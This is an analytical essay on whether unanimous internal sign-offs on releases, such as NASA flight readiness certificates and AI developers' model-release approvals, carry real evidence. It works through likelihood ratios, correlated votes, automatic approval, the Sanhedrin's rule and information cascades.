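# Is unanimous internal sign-off on a release informative? Independent judgment, herding and groupthink

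## What a sign-off is, and what would make it informative

A release sign-off is the recorded approval of a release or launch by designated people inside an organisation. Organisations require one before steps they cannot easily undo, such as putting a drug on the market, launching a crewed spacecraft or giving the public access to a new AI model. Several people usually have to approve, and often all of them do. Whether unanimous approval should reassure regulators, customers and journalists depends on how the reviewers reached their verdicts, which the signatures do not show.

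### Who signs, on what material and in what order

At NASA, the sign-off is the Certificate of Flight Readiness. All members of the review board for Boeing's Starliner capsule signed it at the end of their meeting in July 2021 (NASA, 2021). Associate Administrator Amit Kshatriya signed the certificate for Artemis II, a test flight to take four astronauts around the Moon, on March 12, 2026 (NASA, 2026). Under NASA's directive on launch reviews, a flight readiness review takes place about three days before launch. A launch readiness review follows, at least a day before launch, to close any open items. Managers then sign the certificate, and a final poll comes before the commitment to launch.

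AI developers ask for fewer signatures. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reads reports on what a model can do and on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI (2025) said the committee has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk and refers to the older framework for the details of who decides. Those details may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the older framework in August 2026 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

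Anthropic sets out a different order in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026). Every three to six months, subject experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models. Colleagues comment on it, with instructions to look for weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then receive the report and the comments and decide whether to approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

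At both companies, then, the approvers rely mainly on documents written by other employees, and they all use the same documents. OpenAI's group may also request outside opinions, and Anthropic says it will usually seek them.

### What it costs to refuse

A signature is more informative if the signer could easily have withheld it. NASA has built a separate chain of command partly for this purpose. In a seminar at the agency, Leitner (2023) described "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, whose powers come from the Administrator through a line parallel to programme management. They oversee formal dissent, in which an employee's objection can rise level by level to the Administrator. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, an older text, requires the dissenter to ask specifically for the objection to go on record. A reviewer who has a milder doubt, or who doesn't want a dispute,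 may therefore leave no record of it.

In June 2006, NASA's safety director, Bryan O'Connor, and chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted "no-go" on the shuttle Discovery because foam coming off the external tank could, in the worst case, lead to the loss of the vehicle. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reported that they added handwritten notes to the certificate saying they did not oppose the Administrator's decision to fly, since the crew could await rescue in the space station. Spaceflight Now described both men as declining to concur. Yet their signatures are on the certificate, with some of the printed words crossed out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. A count of signatures would therefore have included two approvals that the signers had withheld. The two men may have found it easier to refuse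 because their refusal did not stop the launch.

Objections at OpenAI have a similar limit. The company's leadership appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Members therefore have no veto, and they rely for reappointment on people who may want the launch. This gives them an incentive to agree, though it doesn't prove that any member has agreed for that reason. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation when they report possible breaches of its policy. But a reviewer who thinks colleagues have underestimated a risk has no breach to report, and the promise does not clearly cover that case.

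### The likelihood ratio

To call a unanimous sign-off "informative" is to say that it should change an observer's estimate of whether the release is sound. "Sound" here means free of the faults that the reviewers are there to catch, and "flawed" means that the release has at least one of them. The likelihood ratio measures the size of the change:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the release is sound) ÷ P(observation, if the release is flawed)

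P stands for probability. A ratio of 3 means that the observation is three times likelier with a sound release than with a flawed one. A ratio of 1 means that the observer has learned nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the release. The observer begins with prior odds, the odds that the release is sound before any reviewer has spoken, and multiplies:

odds afterwards = prior odds × likelihood ratio

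The observation can be one signature or the whole set, and the whole set is the safer choice. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, illustrates why with an eyewitness whose story would clear the defendant but is odd enough to sound invented. If a second, independent witness tells a similarly odd story, the two together may have more force than the sum of their separate effects, because two liars who had never been in contact would be unlikely to invent the same thing. The ratio therefore has to compare the probability of both testimonies together under each hypothesis. If the witnesses met beforehand, a single invention would account for both stories, and the second would add little.

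### Five signatures, two panels

Suppose an organisation has five reviewers and four in five of the releases they review are sound, so the prior odds that a release is sound are 4 to 1. Each reviewer approves a release if they find no fault in it, which happens with probability 0.9 if the release is sound and 0.3 if it is flawed. These illustrative figures describe a reviewer with some skill who misses a fair number of faults.

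One approval has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 and raises the odds that the release is sound from 4:1 to 12:1. One refusal has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or one seventh, and lowers the odds from 4:1 to 4:7, a probability of about 36 per cent. So a refusal from such a reviewer changes the observer's estimate more than an approval does.

Suppose two panels of five reviewers each approve a release unanimously. In the first panel, each reviewer has made an independent assessment, which is a judgment reached from their own examination before learning what colleagues thought. In the second, one reviewer has examined the release and the other four have copied the verdict. Those four hold an inherited belief, because they took the conclusion that the release is sound from a colleague, a superior or an earlier document without checking it themselves.

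| | Five independent assessments | One assessment, copied four times |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five approve a sound release | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.9 |
| Chance that all five approve a flawed release | 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3⁵ = 243 | 3 |
| Odds that a unanimously approved release is sound | 972 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Flawed releases with five approvals, per 1,000 reviewed | about 0.5 | 60 |

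The signatures look the same whether or not the reviewers judged independently. An observer who wrongly assumes they did will expect one in 973 unanimously approved releases to be flawed, when the true figure is one in 13.

The multiplication in the middle column assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a release is sound or flawed, one reviewer's verdict does not help us predict another's. Good reviewers will still tend to agree under this assumption, because their verdicts all depend on the quality of the release. In the example, a reviewer approves 78 per cent of all releases but about 85 per cent of those a colleague has already approved, even when the two have never spoken, because the colleague's approval is evidence that the release is sound. The assumption fails only if reviewers agree more than the quality of the release can explain.

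A long record of votes would help to tell the two panels apart. The independent panel approves unanimously in about 47 per cent of cases and the copying panel in 78 per cent, and the copying panel never splits. But many observers see only the products that were released. Under a veto rule, where a release needs every reviewer's approval, each of those products will carry five signatures, whichever panel reviewed it.

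### Five routes to unanimity

Five reviewers might all sign off for several reasons. The evidence may be clear and the case easy. A common cause may push all their verdicts in the same direction. They may copy each other or keep quiet about private doubts. Or someone may have selected the reviewers or the cases before the vote.

A common cause is a shared source, such as one test report or one assumption about how people will use a product. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give the example of a police line-up in which the suspect is conspicuous or the officers direct the witnesses towards him. The witnesses may never meet and may all answer honestly, yet the same defect pushes them all towards the same man. Five reviewers are in the same position if they all rely on a single test that passes 90 per cent of sound releases and 30 per cent of flawed ones.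 Their five approvals then have a ratio of 3, the same as if four had copied the fifth. Each reviewer may have studied the test report alone and with care, so the assessments are independent in the sense given above, but they are not conditionally independent. The extreme form is automatic approval, in which a panel approves a release whatever its quality.

When reviewers copy each other, their verdicts depend on each other directly. Copying can be reasonable: a reviewer who knows little about cryptography does well to trust a colleague who knows a great deal, and in an information cascade each person rationally follows the earlier choices and sets aside their own evidence. The order of review matters because reviewers cannot copy a verdict they have not heard. Anthropic's executives see their colleagues' comments before they decide. This brings objections to the people who can act on them,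 but it also means an observer cannot count the executives' approval as a separate reading of the evidence.

When reviewers stay silent about faults they find, their private judgments are unaffected, but the sign-off record no longer reflects them accurately. Suppose the five reviewers examine the release independently, but a reviewer who finds a fault signs anyway half the time. The chance of a signature is then 0.95 for a sound release and 0.65 for a flawed one. Five signatures have a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 instead of 243, and the odds that the release is sound are about 27 to 1 instead of 972 to 1. Reviewers may stay silent because they fear for their positions or because of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's striving for agreement at the expense of critical appraisal.

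Before anybody votes, an organisation can select reviewers who approve readily, and it can keep weak cases away from them. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that "many other times" it had asked for more data "prior to final review", which had itself delayed the model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and notes that the public lacks details of when and why the committee acted. A tally of final votes could miss most of that activity. A study of approvals for released models would also miss GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

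Withdrawing weak cases is good practice, but it can make the reviewers' approval uninformative. In the example, the product team could itself run the test that passes 90 per cent of sound releases and 30 per cent of flawed ones, and withdraw whatever fails. Of 1,000 releases, 720 sound and 60 flawed ones would then go forward, a ratio of 12 to 1. If the reviewers look only at the same test result, they approve everything, and their vote has a likelihood ratio of 1. An observer is right to trust the release at 12 to 1, but that confidence comes from the team's filter. To add information, the reviewers would have to look for faults that the test misses.

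When the evidence is clear, competent reviewers who work separately will agree, and they would have agreed just as readily to refuse a plainly bad release. If each of five reviewers independently approves a clearly sound release with probability 0.99, all five approve it about 95% of the time, without any copying, pressure or selection. So a run of unanimous votes on minor updates to a well-understood product is no reason for suspicion.

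Under ancient Jewish law, however, as Gunn and colleagues recount, the Sanhedrin, a court with 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges found guilty. The paper's assumptions show when such a rule makes sense. In a fair trial, each judge convicts a guilty defendant with probability 0.75, a figure from research on juries, so 23 independent judges would all convict a guilty defendant about once in 750 trials. In a biased trial, each judge convicts with probability 0.95 whatever the facts, and all 23 do so about three times in ten. Even if only one trial in a hundred is biased, most unanimous convictions come from biased trials. But if each fair judge convicts a guilty defendant with probability 0.99, as for a crime committed in front of a crowd, all 23 do so in 79 trials out of 100, and nearly all unanimous convictions come from fair trials. The rule therefore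 makes sense only if the case is hard enough for fair judges to disagree, and an outsider who has seen only the signatures on a release usually does not know how hard the decision was.

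## How much agreement is worth when approvals share a cause

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published what is still the best-known argument for trusting a group over any one of its members. He considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, compare the votes to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth.

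If voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time with five voters, 75 per cent with eleven and about 98 per cent with 101. Accuracy rises because the share of correct votes settles near 60 per cent as more people vote, and any share above half wins.

The theorem needs both of its premises. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. Additional voters are useful because they judge independently. If 100 voters repeat the verdict of one who is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time. If voters of the same accuracy repeat a single verdict on half of all questions and judge independently on the other half, the majority can be right at most 80 per cent of the time, however many people vote.

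Condorcet wrote about majorities, whereas a release often needs everybody's approval, but his result and the likelihood ratio of 243 for five approvals both assume independent verdicts. If voters recognise sound and flawed releases equally well, multiplying their likelihood ratios makes the strength of the evidence depend only on the margin between approvals and refusals. Each refusal cancels one approval, so a vote of 5 to 0 is as strong as one of 55 to 50, and one more approval always strengthens the case. This rule can fail when verdicts share a cause.

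### Votes that err together

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but a common cause can still make them err together. Besides shared evidence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists as common causes the methods and hypotheses that everyone has learned, and conditions such as noise or heat that impair everyone's judgment.

Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, described such dependence using the correlation between each pair of voters, and saw free speech as a way to keep those correlations low. Berg (1993), in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*, showed that majorities do better when votes are less dependent, because correct votes are then more likely to offset other voters' mistakes. Larger groups can still outperform smaller ones when votes are somewhat dependent, but not always. Kaniovski (2008)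 proved that adding jurors whose votes are positively correlated can make a jury less reliable until it reaches a certain size, and more reliable after that.

For numerical estimates, a simple formula gives the loss. Suppose n experts estimate a quantity with equally large errors, every pair of errors has correlation ρ, and someone averages the estimates. The average is as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

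effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five experts and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. Two experts count as 1.33, three as 1.5 and four as 1.6, so the fifth adds less than a tenth of an independent estimate. The effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 here, however many experts join. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for normally distributed errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called such upper bounds "remarkably low".

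The formula holds for averaged estimates but only roughly for votes. For the five reviewers, it would replace 3⁵ with 3 to the power 1.67, a ratio of about 6. But a correlation of 0.5 between yes-or-no verdicts can arise in different ways. If all five reviewers share a single verdict half the time and judge separately the other half, five approvals have a ratio of 4.9. If instead the whole panel is stricter on some releases and more lenient on others, with its approval rate following a beta distribution, the same correlation gives a ratio of 7.4. Kaniovski found a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on how often the majority is right. An observer therefore needs to know how the reviewers come to agree, as well as how strongly their verdicts correlate, to judge what a unanimous vote is worth.

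### What shared evidence can establish

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter, that taking common causes into account satisfies the independence premise of Condorcet's theorem but violates its competence premise. Once we hold fixed what the test report says, how good the measurements were and how tired everyone was, we learn nothing more from one reviewer's mistake about another's. But among cases where the evidence happens to mislead, a careful reviewer is more often wrong than right. They conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is an artifact of unjustified premises.

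Their own version of the theorem assumes only that voters are competent more often than incompetent. Majorities in larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the evidence points the right way (plus half the probability that it points neither way). Suppose the evidence is good for 90 per cent of releases and misleading for 10 per cent, and each reviewer follows it correctly with probability 0.8. One reviewer would be right 74 per cent of the time, a majority of five 85 per cent, and a majority of a million 90 per cent.

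Unanimous approvals have the same limit. Suppose a test passes 90 per cent of sound releases and 30 per cent of flawed ones, and reviewers know only its report. Each reviewer approves with probability 0.95 if the report shows a pass and 0.2 if it shows a failure, because people sometimes misread reports or give too much weight to a detail. One approval then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, two have 2.7 and five have 3.0. Further approvals add almost nothing, because five already establish that the release passed the test, and a pass has a ratio of 3. Extra reviewers protect against misreading the report but not against a fault that the test misses.

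Reviewers can exceed the limit by producing new evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example, several doctors each test the same patient for a virus. Each result adds new information, whereas a second doctor reading the first result would add only an interpretation. Even so, something in the patient's body could make every test unreliable. Similarly, five teams that test a product separately could all miss a fault that appears only after months of use.

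Reviewers who share what they know before voting end up with the same sources and are more likely to agree, but each also has more evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann expect that this usually improves judgments, though they acknowledge that groups sometimes spread misleading evidence. After such an exchange, each approval can be more accurate but add less information to the other four.

### When unanimity is weaker than a split vote

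In the cases so far, a common cause makes unanimity less informative than it looks, but a fifth approval still beats a refusal. That can change if the panel sometimes approves automatically, whatever the quality of the release. The launch date may be beyond discussion, for example, or everyone may take the review for a formality. Let λ be the probability of automatic approval, and assume that it is the same for sound and flawed releases. With probability 1 − λ, the five reviewers judge independently, with the same approval rates as before (0.9 and 0.3). Then

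P(five approvals, if sound) = (1 − λ) × 0.9⁵ + λ

P(five approvals, if flawed) = (1 − λ) × 0.3⁵ + λ

At λ = 0.1 these come to 0.631 and 0.102, and the likelihood ratio is about 6.2.

Suppose next that an automatic panel never produces a refusal. A vote of four to one can then come only from reviewers who really judged the release, and its two probabilities are

P(four approvals and one refusal, if sound) = (1 − λ) × 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1

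P(four approvals and one refusal, if flawed) = (1 − λ) × 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7

The factor of 5 is there because any of the five reviewers might be the one who refuses. It cancels in the ratio, as does 1 − λ, so the ratio is 81 ÷ 7, or about 11.6, for any λ. At λ = 0.1, an observer should therefore have more confidence in a release that one reviewer refused to approve than in a release that all five approved.

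To find where the two votes are worth the same, set the ratio for five approvals equal to 81 ÷ 7 and rearrange:

λ ÷ (1 − λ) = (0.9⁵ − (81 ÷ 7) × 0.3⁵) ÷ ((81 ÷ 7) − 1) ≈ 0.053

This gives λ ≈ 0.05. If a panel approves automatically more than about one time in twenty, its unanimous approvals are weaker evidence than its four-to-one approvals. The table uses the earlier assumption that four in five releases are sound.

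| λ | Likelihood ratio of five approvals | Odds that the release is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 972 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 172 | 690 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 192 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 11.7 | 47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 25 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 13 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 6 to 1 |
| Any, with four approvals and one refusal | 11.6 | 46 to 1 |

A small λ has such a large effect because only about 24 in 10,000 flawed releases win five independent approvals. If λ is 0.1, another 1,000 in 10,000 get five approvals automatically, so about 98 per cent of the flawed releases with a unanimous vote were approved automatically. Replacing one approval with a refusal divides the ratio by 21, from 243 to 11.6, but it also proves that the panel was not automatic. With three approvals and two refusals, the ratio is 0.55, which counts against the release.

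Adding reviewers does not solve the problem, because beyond a certain number it lowers the ratio. At λ = 0.1, the ratio for unanimous approval is 2.5 with one reviewer, 6.1 with three, 6.4 with four, 6.2 with five, 4.1 with ten and 2.1 with twenty. Even when a release is sound, twenty reviewers who really judge it will all approve it only about 12 per cent of the time, so a unanimous panel of twenty is quite likely to be an automatic one. In this model the ratio never falls below 1, so unanimity can become almost uninformative but does not become evidence of a flaw.

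The effective-number formula would not capture this effect. At λ = 0.1, the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on flawed releases is only 0.19. With that correlation, the formula counts the five reviewers as almost three independent ones and gives a ratio of about 23. The true ratio is 6.2, because the dependence comes entirely from cases where all five approve together.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that automatic approval never produces a refusal. An organisation that wants to look rigorous might arrange a token one. If λ is 0.1 and more than about 18 per cent of the automatic panels include a token refusal, five approvals are again better evidence than four. Outsiders cannot compare the two under a veto rule, because a single refusal stops the release. The comparison matters where refusals are recorded but do not stop the release, as when two senior NASA officials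 voted against launching Discovery in 2006.

### Identity parades and prime numbers

Gunn and colleagues derived the same pattern for police line-ups. In their model, a witness picks out the suspect with probability 0.52 if he is guilty and 0.13 if he is innocent. They took these rates from an experiment in which 48 per cent of participants failed to identify the culprit when he was present, and 80 per cent picked somebody when he was absent. They divided the 80 per cent by the six people in the line-up to get 0.13. There is also a small probability that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect with probability 0.9, whether or not he is guilty.

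If a suspect is initially equally likely to be guilty or innocent and one identity parade in 100 is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at about 94 per cent with three unanimous witnesses and falls as more agree. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

The paper also applies the argument to computers that check whether a large number is prime, as some encryption systems need to do. The usual test may pass a number that is not prime, but each run catches such a number with a probability of at least 0.75, so 64 runs should bring the chance of a mistake down to 2⁻¹²⁸. This assumes that the computer works. Using Google's data on memory errors, Gunn and colleagues put the chance that a particular bit of the program has flipped within a month at about 2.6 in 10 trillion. If flipping that bit makes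 the test accept every number, further runs are useless, and the risk of a mistake is more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical figure. All 64 results depend on the same machine, just as any number of reviewers could depend on the same faulty test rig.

### The Sanhedrin's rule

Torun Dewan, a scholar at the London School of Economics, has used a similar model to explain why the Sanhedrin acquitted a defendant whom all its judges wished to convict. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, treats the rule as a defence against capture, meaning that a ruler or a powerful litigant dictates the verdict. With probability λ the whole bench is captured and convicts whatever the facts. Otherwise each of the n judges independently reaches the right verdict with probability p, which is above one half. For k votes to convict, with k less than n, the likelihood ratio in favour of guilt is

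(p ÷ (1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ

which rises with every vote. At k = n the captured benches come in, and the ratio falls towards 1 as λ grows. Above some value of λ, a unanimous conviction is weaker evidence of guilt than a conviction with one judge dissenting. A court that demands strong proof may then rightly convict on 22 votes out of 23 and acquit on 23. The release example works in the same way: at λ = 0.1, an observer who insists on odds of at least 30 to 1 would accept a release approved by four votes to one, at 46 to 1, and reject one approved unanimously, at 25 to 1.

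For a bench of 23 whose judges are right three times in four, the two ratios cross when λ is only about one in nine trillion. That figure is so small because the model assumes independent votes. Twenty-two such votes against one would favour guilt by 3²¹, or about ten billion to one, and no trial produces evidence that strong when all the judges hear the same witnesses. Dewan's conclusion that unanimity can be weaker evidence than near-unanimity does not depend on such extreme numbers, but his model exaggerates how easily this happens.

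Dewan then lets the captor decide whether to act. If a unanimous vote cannot convict, a captor who controls every judge gains nothing unless one of them pretends to dissent. In Dewan's account, the Sanhedrin made this pretence difficult because two scribes wrote down each judge's reasons and the court reconsidered the case overnight. Where a dissent needs no reasons, a captor can easily stage one, and the rule gives no protection. Dewan also accepts that many captured courts never aim at unanimity. After 2015, Poland's governing party packed the Constitutional Tribunal to secure a reliable majority, and the remaining independent judges kept dissenting. In the Moscow show trials, by contrast, the regime wanted particular people condemned, and the convictions came without dissent.

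Dewan argues that someone who captures a court to guarantee a conviction must control every judge, since one honest vote could save the defendant. This seems inconsistent with a court that could convict by 13 votes to 10. The argument applies better to a release that any reviewer can veto, because anyone determined to launch needs every signature. Pressure on the reviewers will therefore tend to produce unanimity.

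The rule's meaning is disputed. The Talmud explains that the court must put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points in the defendant's favour. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier of Jewish law, applied the rule to judges who all favour conviction when the case opens, because nobody on such a bench will argue for the defendant. Dewan takes the Talmud's wording to mean the judges' settled view and holds that his result stands on either reading, since a captured bench is unanimous throughout. But discussion brings honest judges closer together, so their unanimity is less surprising at the end of a trial than at the start, and should arouse less suspicion. Others doubt that the rule freed anyone. A reader commenting online on Gunn and colleagues' paper, for example, took it to mean only that a court should stay open to new evidence. Neither Maimonides's reading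 nor the Talmud's explanation is based on the probability of capture, so the rule is at best a precedent for distrusting unanimity, and the statistical reasons for doing so are modern.

### How far the result depends on assumed numbers

The reader was replying to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post about the paper. Gelman thought its conclusions mostly reasonable, "if a bit exaggerated". He objected to a news report's claim that, as more witnesses agree, their chance of being right falls until it is no better than a random guess. He suspected that the result depended on an assumption of independence, and he pointed out that the paper had no data from real line-ups. He also complained that people were too willing to apply mathematics to particular real situations.

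The "random guess" result partly reflects the starting probability that Gunn and colleagues chose. In their model, as the number of unanimous witnesses becomes very large, the probability of guilt returns to its starting value, which they set at 50 per cent. For the panel of reviewers, unlimited unanimity would lead back to odds of 4 to 1. The complaint about data is stronger. The witnesses' error rates come from an experiment, but Gunn and colleagues assumed both the frequency of biased parades and the 90 per cent chance that a witness at one picks the suspect. They suspected that a failure rate below 1 per cent was too optimistic. Another of Gelman's readers pointed out that a parade can mislead every witness without any misconduct, so an estimate of λ must include innocent causes too.

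A four-to-one vote is better evidence than five approvals only if λ is large enough. An observer who thinks λ could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2 should put the ratio for five approvals somewhere between 27 and 3.3. The ratio for a four-to-one vote, 11.6, lies inside that range, so this observer cannot say which vote is better evidence. A much smaller λ is enough to make the 243 that independence would give far too high. Even at λ = 0.01, the ratio for five approvals is 48, about a fifth of that figure.

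Gelman was also right to ask about independence. The four-to-one vote is such strong evidence in the example because the reviewers judge independently whenever they are not approving automatically. If they all rely on the single test report described earlier, a four-to-one vote has a ratio of 2.8. Five approvals have a ratio of 3.0 without automatic approval and 2.4 if λ is 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the split vote is still slightly better evidence, but the difference is too small to matter to most observers.

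An organisation would find it hard to measure λ from its own votes. The five reviewers would approve unanimously in 47 per cent of cases with λ = 0 and in 53 per cent with λ = 0.1. To detect that difference reliably, the organisation would need around 700 reviews and would already have to know how often its reviewers make mistakes. Votes on flawed releases would be far more informative, because the reviewers would unanimously approve about 2 in 1,000 of them at λ = 0 and 102 in 1,000 at λ = 0.1. But an organisation rarely knows which releases are flawed when its reviewers vote, unless it has planted the faults itself.

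### Failures that still follow the truth

Automatic approval is an extreme assumption, because an automatic panel's vote has nothing to do with the release. People who copy each other are usually copying someone who looked at something. Suppose that with probability c one reviewer examines the release and the other four repeat the verdict, and that otherwise all five judge independently. The likelihood ratio of five approvals is then

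((1 − c) × 0.9⁵ + c × 0.9) ÷ ((1 − c) × 0.3⁵ + c × 0.3)

At c = 0.1 the ratio is about 19, compared with 6.2 for the same amount of automatic approval. Even if the four always copy, the ratio is still 3. With copying, unanimity remains weakly informative however large the panel grows, whereas with automatic approval its ratio falls towards 1.

Dewan makes this distinction when he separates capture from an information cascade, whose direction depends on what the first people saw and so stays connected to the truth. He says a cascade would not produce the clean reversal in his model. In the five-reviewer example a reversal is still possible, but it takes much more copying than automatic approval. Five approvals fall below the 11.6 of a four-to-one vote only when c exceeds about 0.18, whereas a λ of 0.05 was enough with automatic approval. This also assumes that copied verdicts never include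 a refusal.

Reviewers may also be careless without approving automatically. Gunn and colleagues consider an archaeologist who tests a Roman pot repeatedly to learn whether it came from Britain or Italy. A few potteries used an additive that spoils the test. If the spoiled test gives the same mix of results for both countries, a long run of positive results eventually points to the additive without indicating the country. But if the spoiled test still slightly favours the right answer, confidence first falls and then climbs back towards certainty as many weak results add up. Similarly, a large panel of hurried reviewers would become informative again if each took a brief look of their own and their mistakes were independent.

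Automatic approval may instead be more common when the release is flawed. A troubled project may be late and over budget, and its managers may press hardest for signatures. Suppose that a panel approves automatically 5 per cent of the time when the release is sound and 30 per cent when it is flawed. Five approvals then have a likelihood ratio of about 2. With twenty reviewers the ratio is 0.55, so unanimous approval should lower confidence that the release is sound.

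## Models of reviewers who respond to each other

Economists have shown that careful people who want only to decide correctly can end up repeating one or two early verdicts. They have also shown that a veto rule can give a reviewer a reason to sign off despite her own finding against release, even in a secret ballot.

### Approvals given in sequence

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. In the simplest version of their model, applied here to a release, the release is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each reviewer examines it privately and reaches a favourable or an unfavourable finding, which is right with probability 0.7. The findings are independent of each other, given whether the release is sound or flawed. Each reviewer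 sees the earlier verdicts, but not the findings behind them, and approves if the release then looks more likely to be sound than flawed. A reviewer who thinks the two equally likely tosses a coin.

Ann goes first and has only her own finding to go on, so her verdict reveals it. Suppose she approves. Bob approves too if his finding is favourable. If it is unfavourable, it cancels Ann's, and he tosses the coin. If Bob approves, Carol knows that Ann's finding was favourable and that Bob's probably was, so even with an unfavourable finding of her own she thinks the release more likely sound than flawed. She therefore approves whatever she has found. Dan learns nothing from her approval, so he also approves whatever he has found, as does everyone after him, in what is called an information cascade.

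Two refusals from Ann and Bob would start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If Ann and Bob disagree, their verdicts cancel, and Carol decides as if she were the first. The chances for each pair are:

P(both approve, if sound) = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2) = 0.595

P(both approve, if flawed) = 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 2) = 0.195

P(they disagree, sound or flawed) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

Because a disagreement restarts the process, a sound release ends in a cascade of approvals with probability 0.595 ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 0.75. A cascade is therefore right about 75 per cent of the time, hardly better than a single reviewer. The majority vote of five people who hadn't seen each other's verdicts would be right 84 per cent of the time.

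The likelihood ratio of two opening approvals is 0.595 ÷ 0.195, or about 3.05. It stays there however many approvals follow, because the later reviewers would have approved whatever they found. Seeing just two favourable findings directly would give a ratio of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4. Even an endless run of approvals is weaker evidence than that, because Bob's approval may have come from the coin toss rather than a favourable finding.

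Cascades also begin early. In this example, one has started after two reviewers 79 per cent of the time and after four reviewers 96 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that even when findings are barely better than guesses, the tenth person has only about one chance in a thousand of not being in a cascade.

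Herding can arise even if undecided people don't toss a coin to choose. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) describes a classroom version of the model in which students guess whether an urn holds mostly blue or mostly yellow balls. Each student draws one of its three balls, puts it back without showing the others and announces a guess. A student who is undecided guesses the colour she drew. The first two guesses therefore reveal both draws, but if they match, every later student repeats them, whatever they draw themselves. When two of the three balls are yellow, one class in nine, on average, will begin with two blue draws, and every student in it will wrongly guess blue.

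Abhijit Banerjee published a closely related model, also in 1992. In it, people choose from an unlimited range of options, only one of which brings a reward, and some people have no information. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey that an option close to the right one brings no reward, so a person who suspects that a predecessor has found the right option does best to copy it exactly. Wrong cascades can therefore arise even when people have many more choices than yes and no.

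### A cascade on the panel of five

In the five-reviewer example, the odds start at 4 to 1, and a reviewer multiplies them by 3 if she finds no fault and divides them by 7 if she finds one. Suppose the five now sign in sequence, and each approves if the release is more likely to be sound than flawed. The first approval raises the odds to 12 to 1. If the second reviewer finds a fault, the odds fall to 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7 to 1, so she still approves. The remaining three would do the same. The five signatures therefore depend on one person's examination and together have a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as if the other four had copied the first without thinking.

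Reviewers of a risky product ought to insist on better than even odds, and strictness of this kind delays the cascade.

| Odds of soundness that each reviewer requires | Reviewer at whom the cascade starts | Likelihood ratio of five approvals | Odds that the release is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Second | 3 | 12 to 1 |
| 3 to 1 | Third | 9 | 36 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | Fourth | 27 | 108 to 1 |

Even the strictest of these panels produces odds well below the 972 to 1 that five independent assessments would give. The reviewers could not be much stricter, because the first reviewer's own examination can never raise the odds above 12 to 1. If they required more than that, she would refuse every release.

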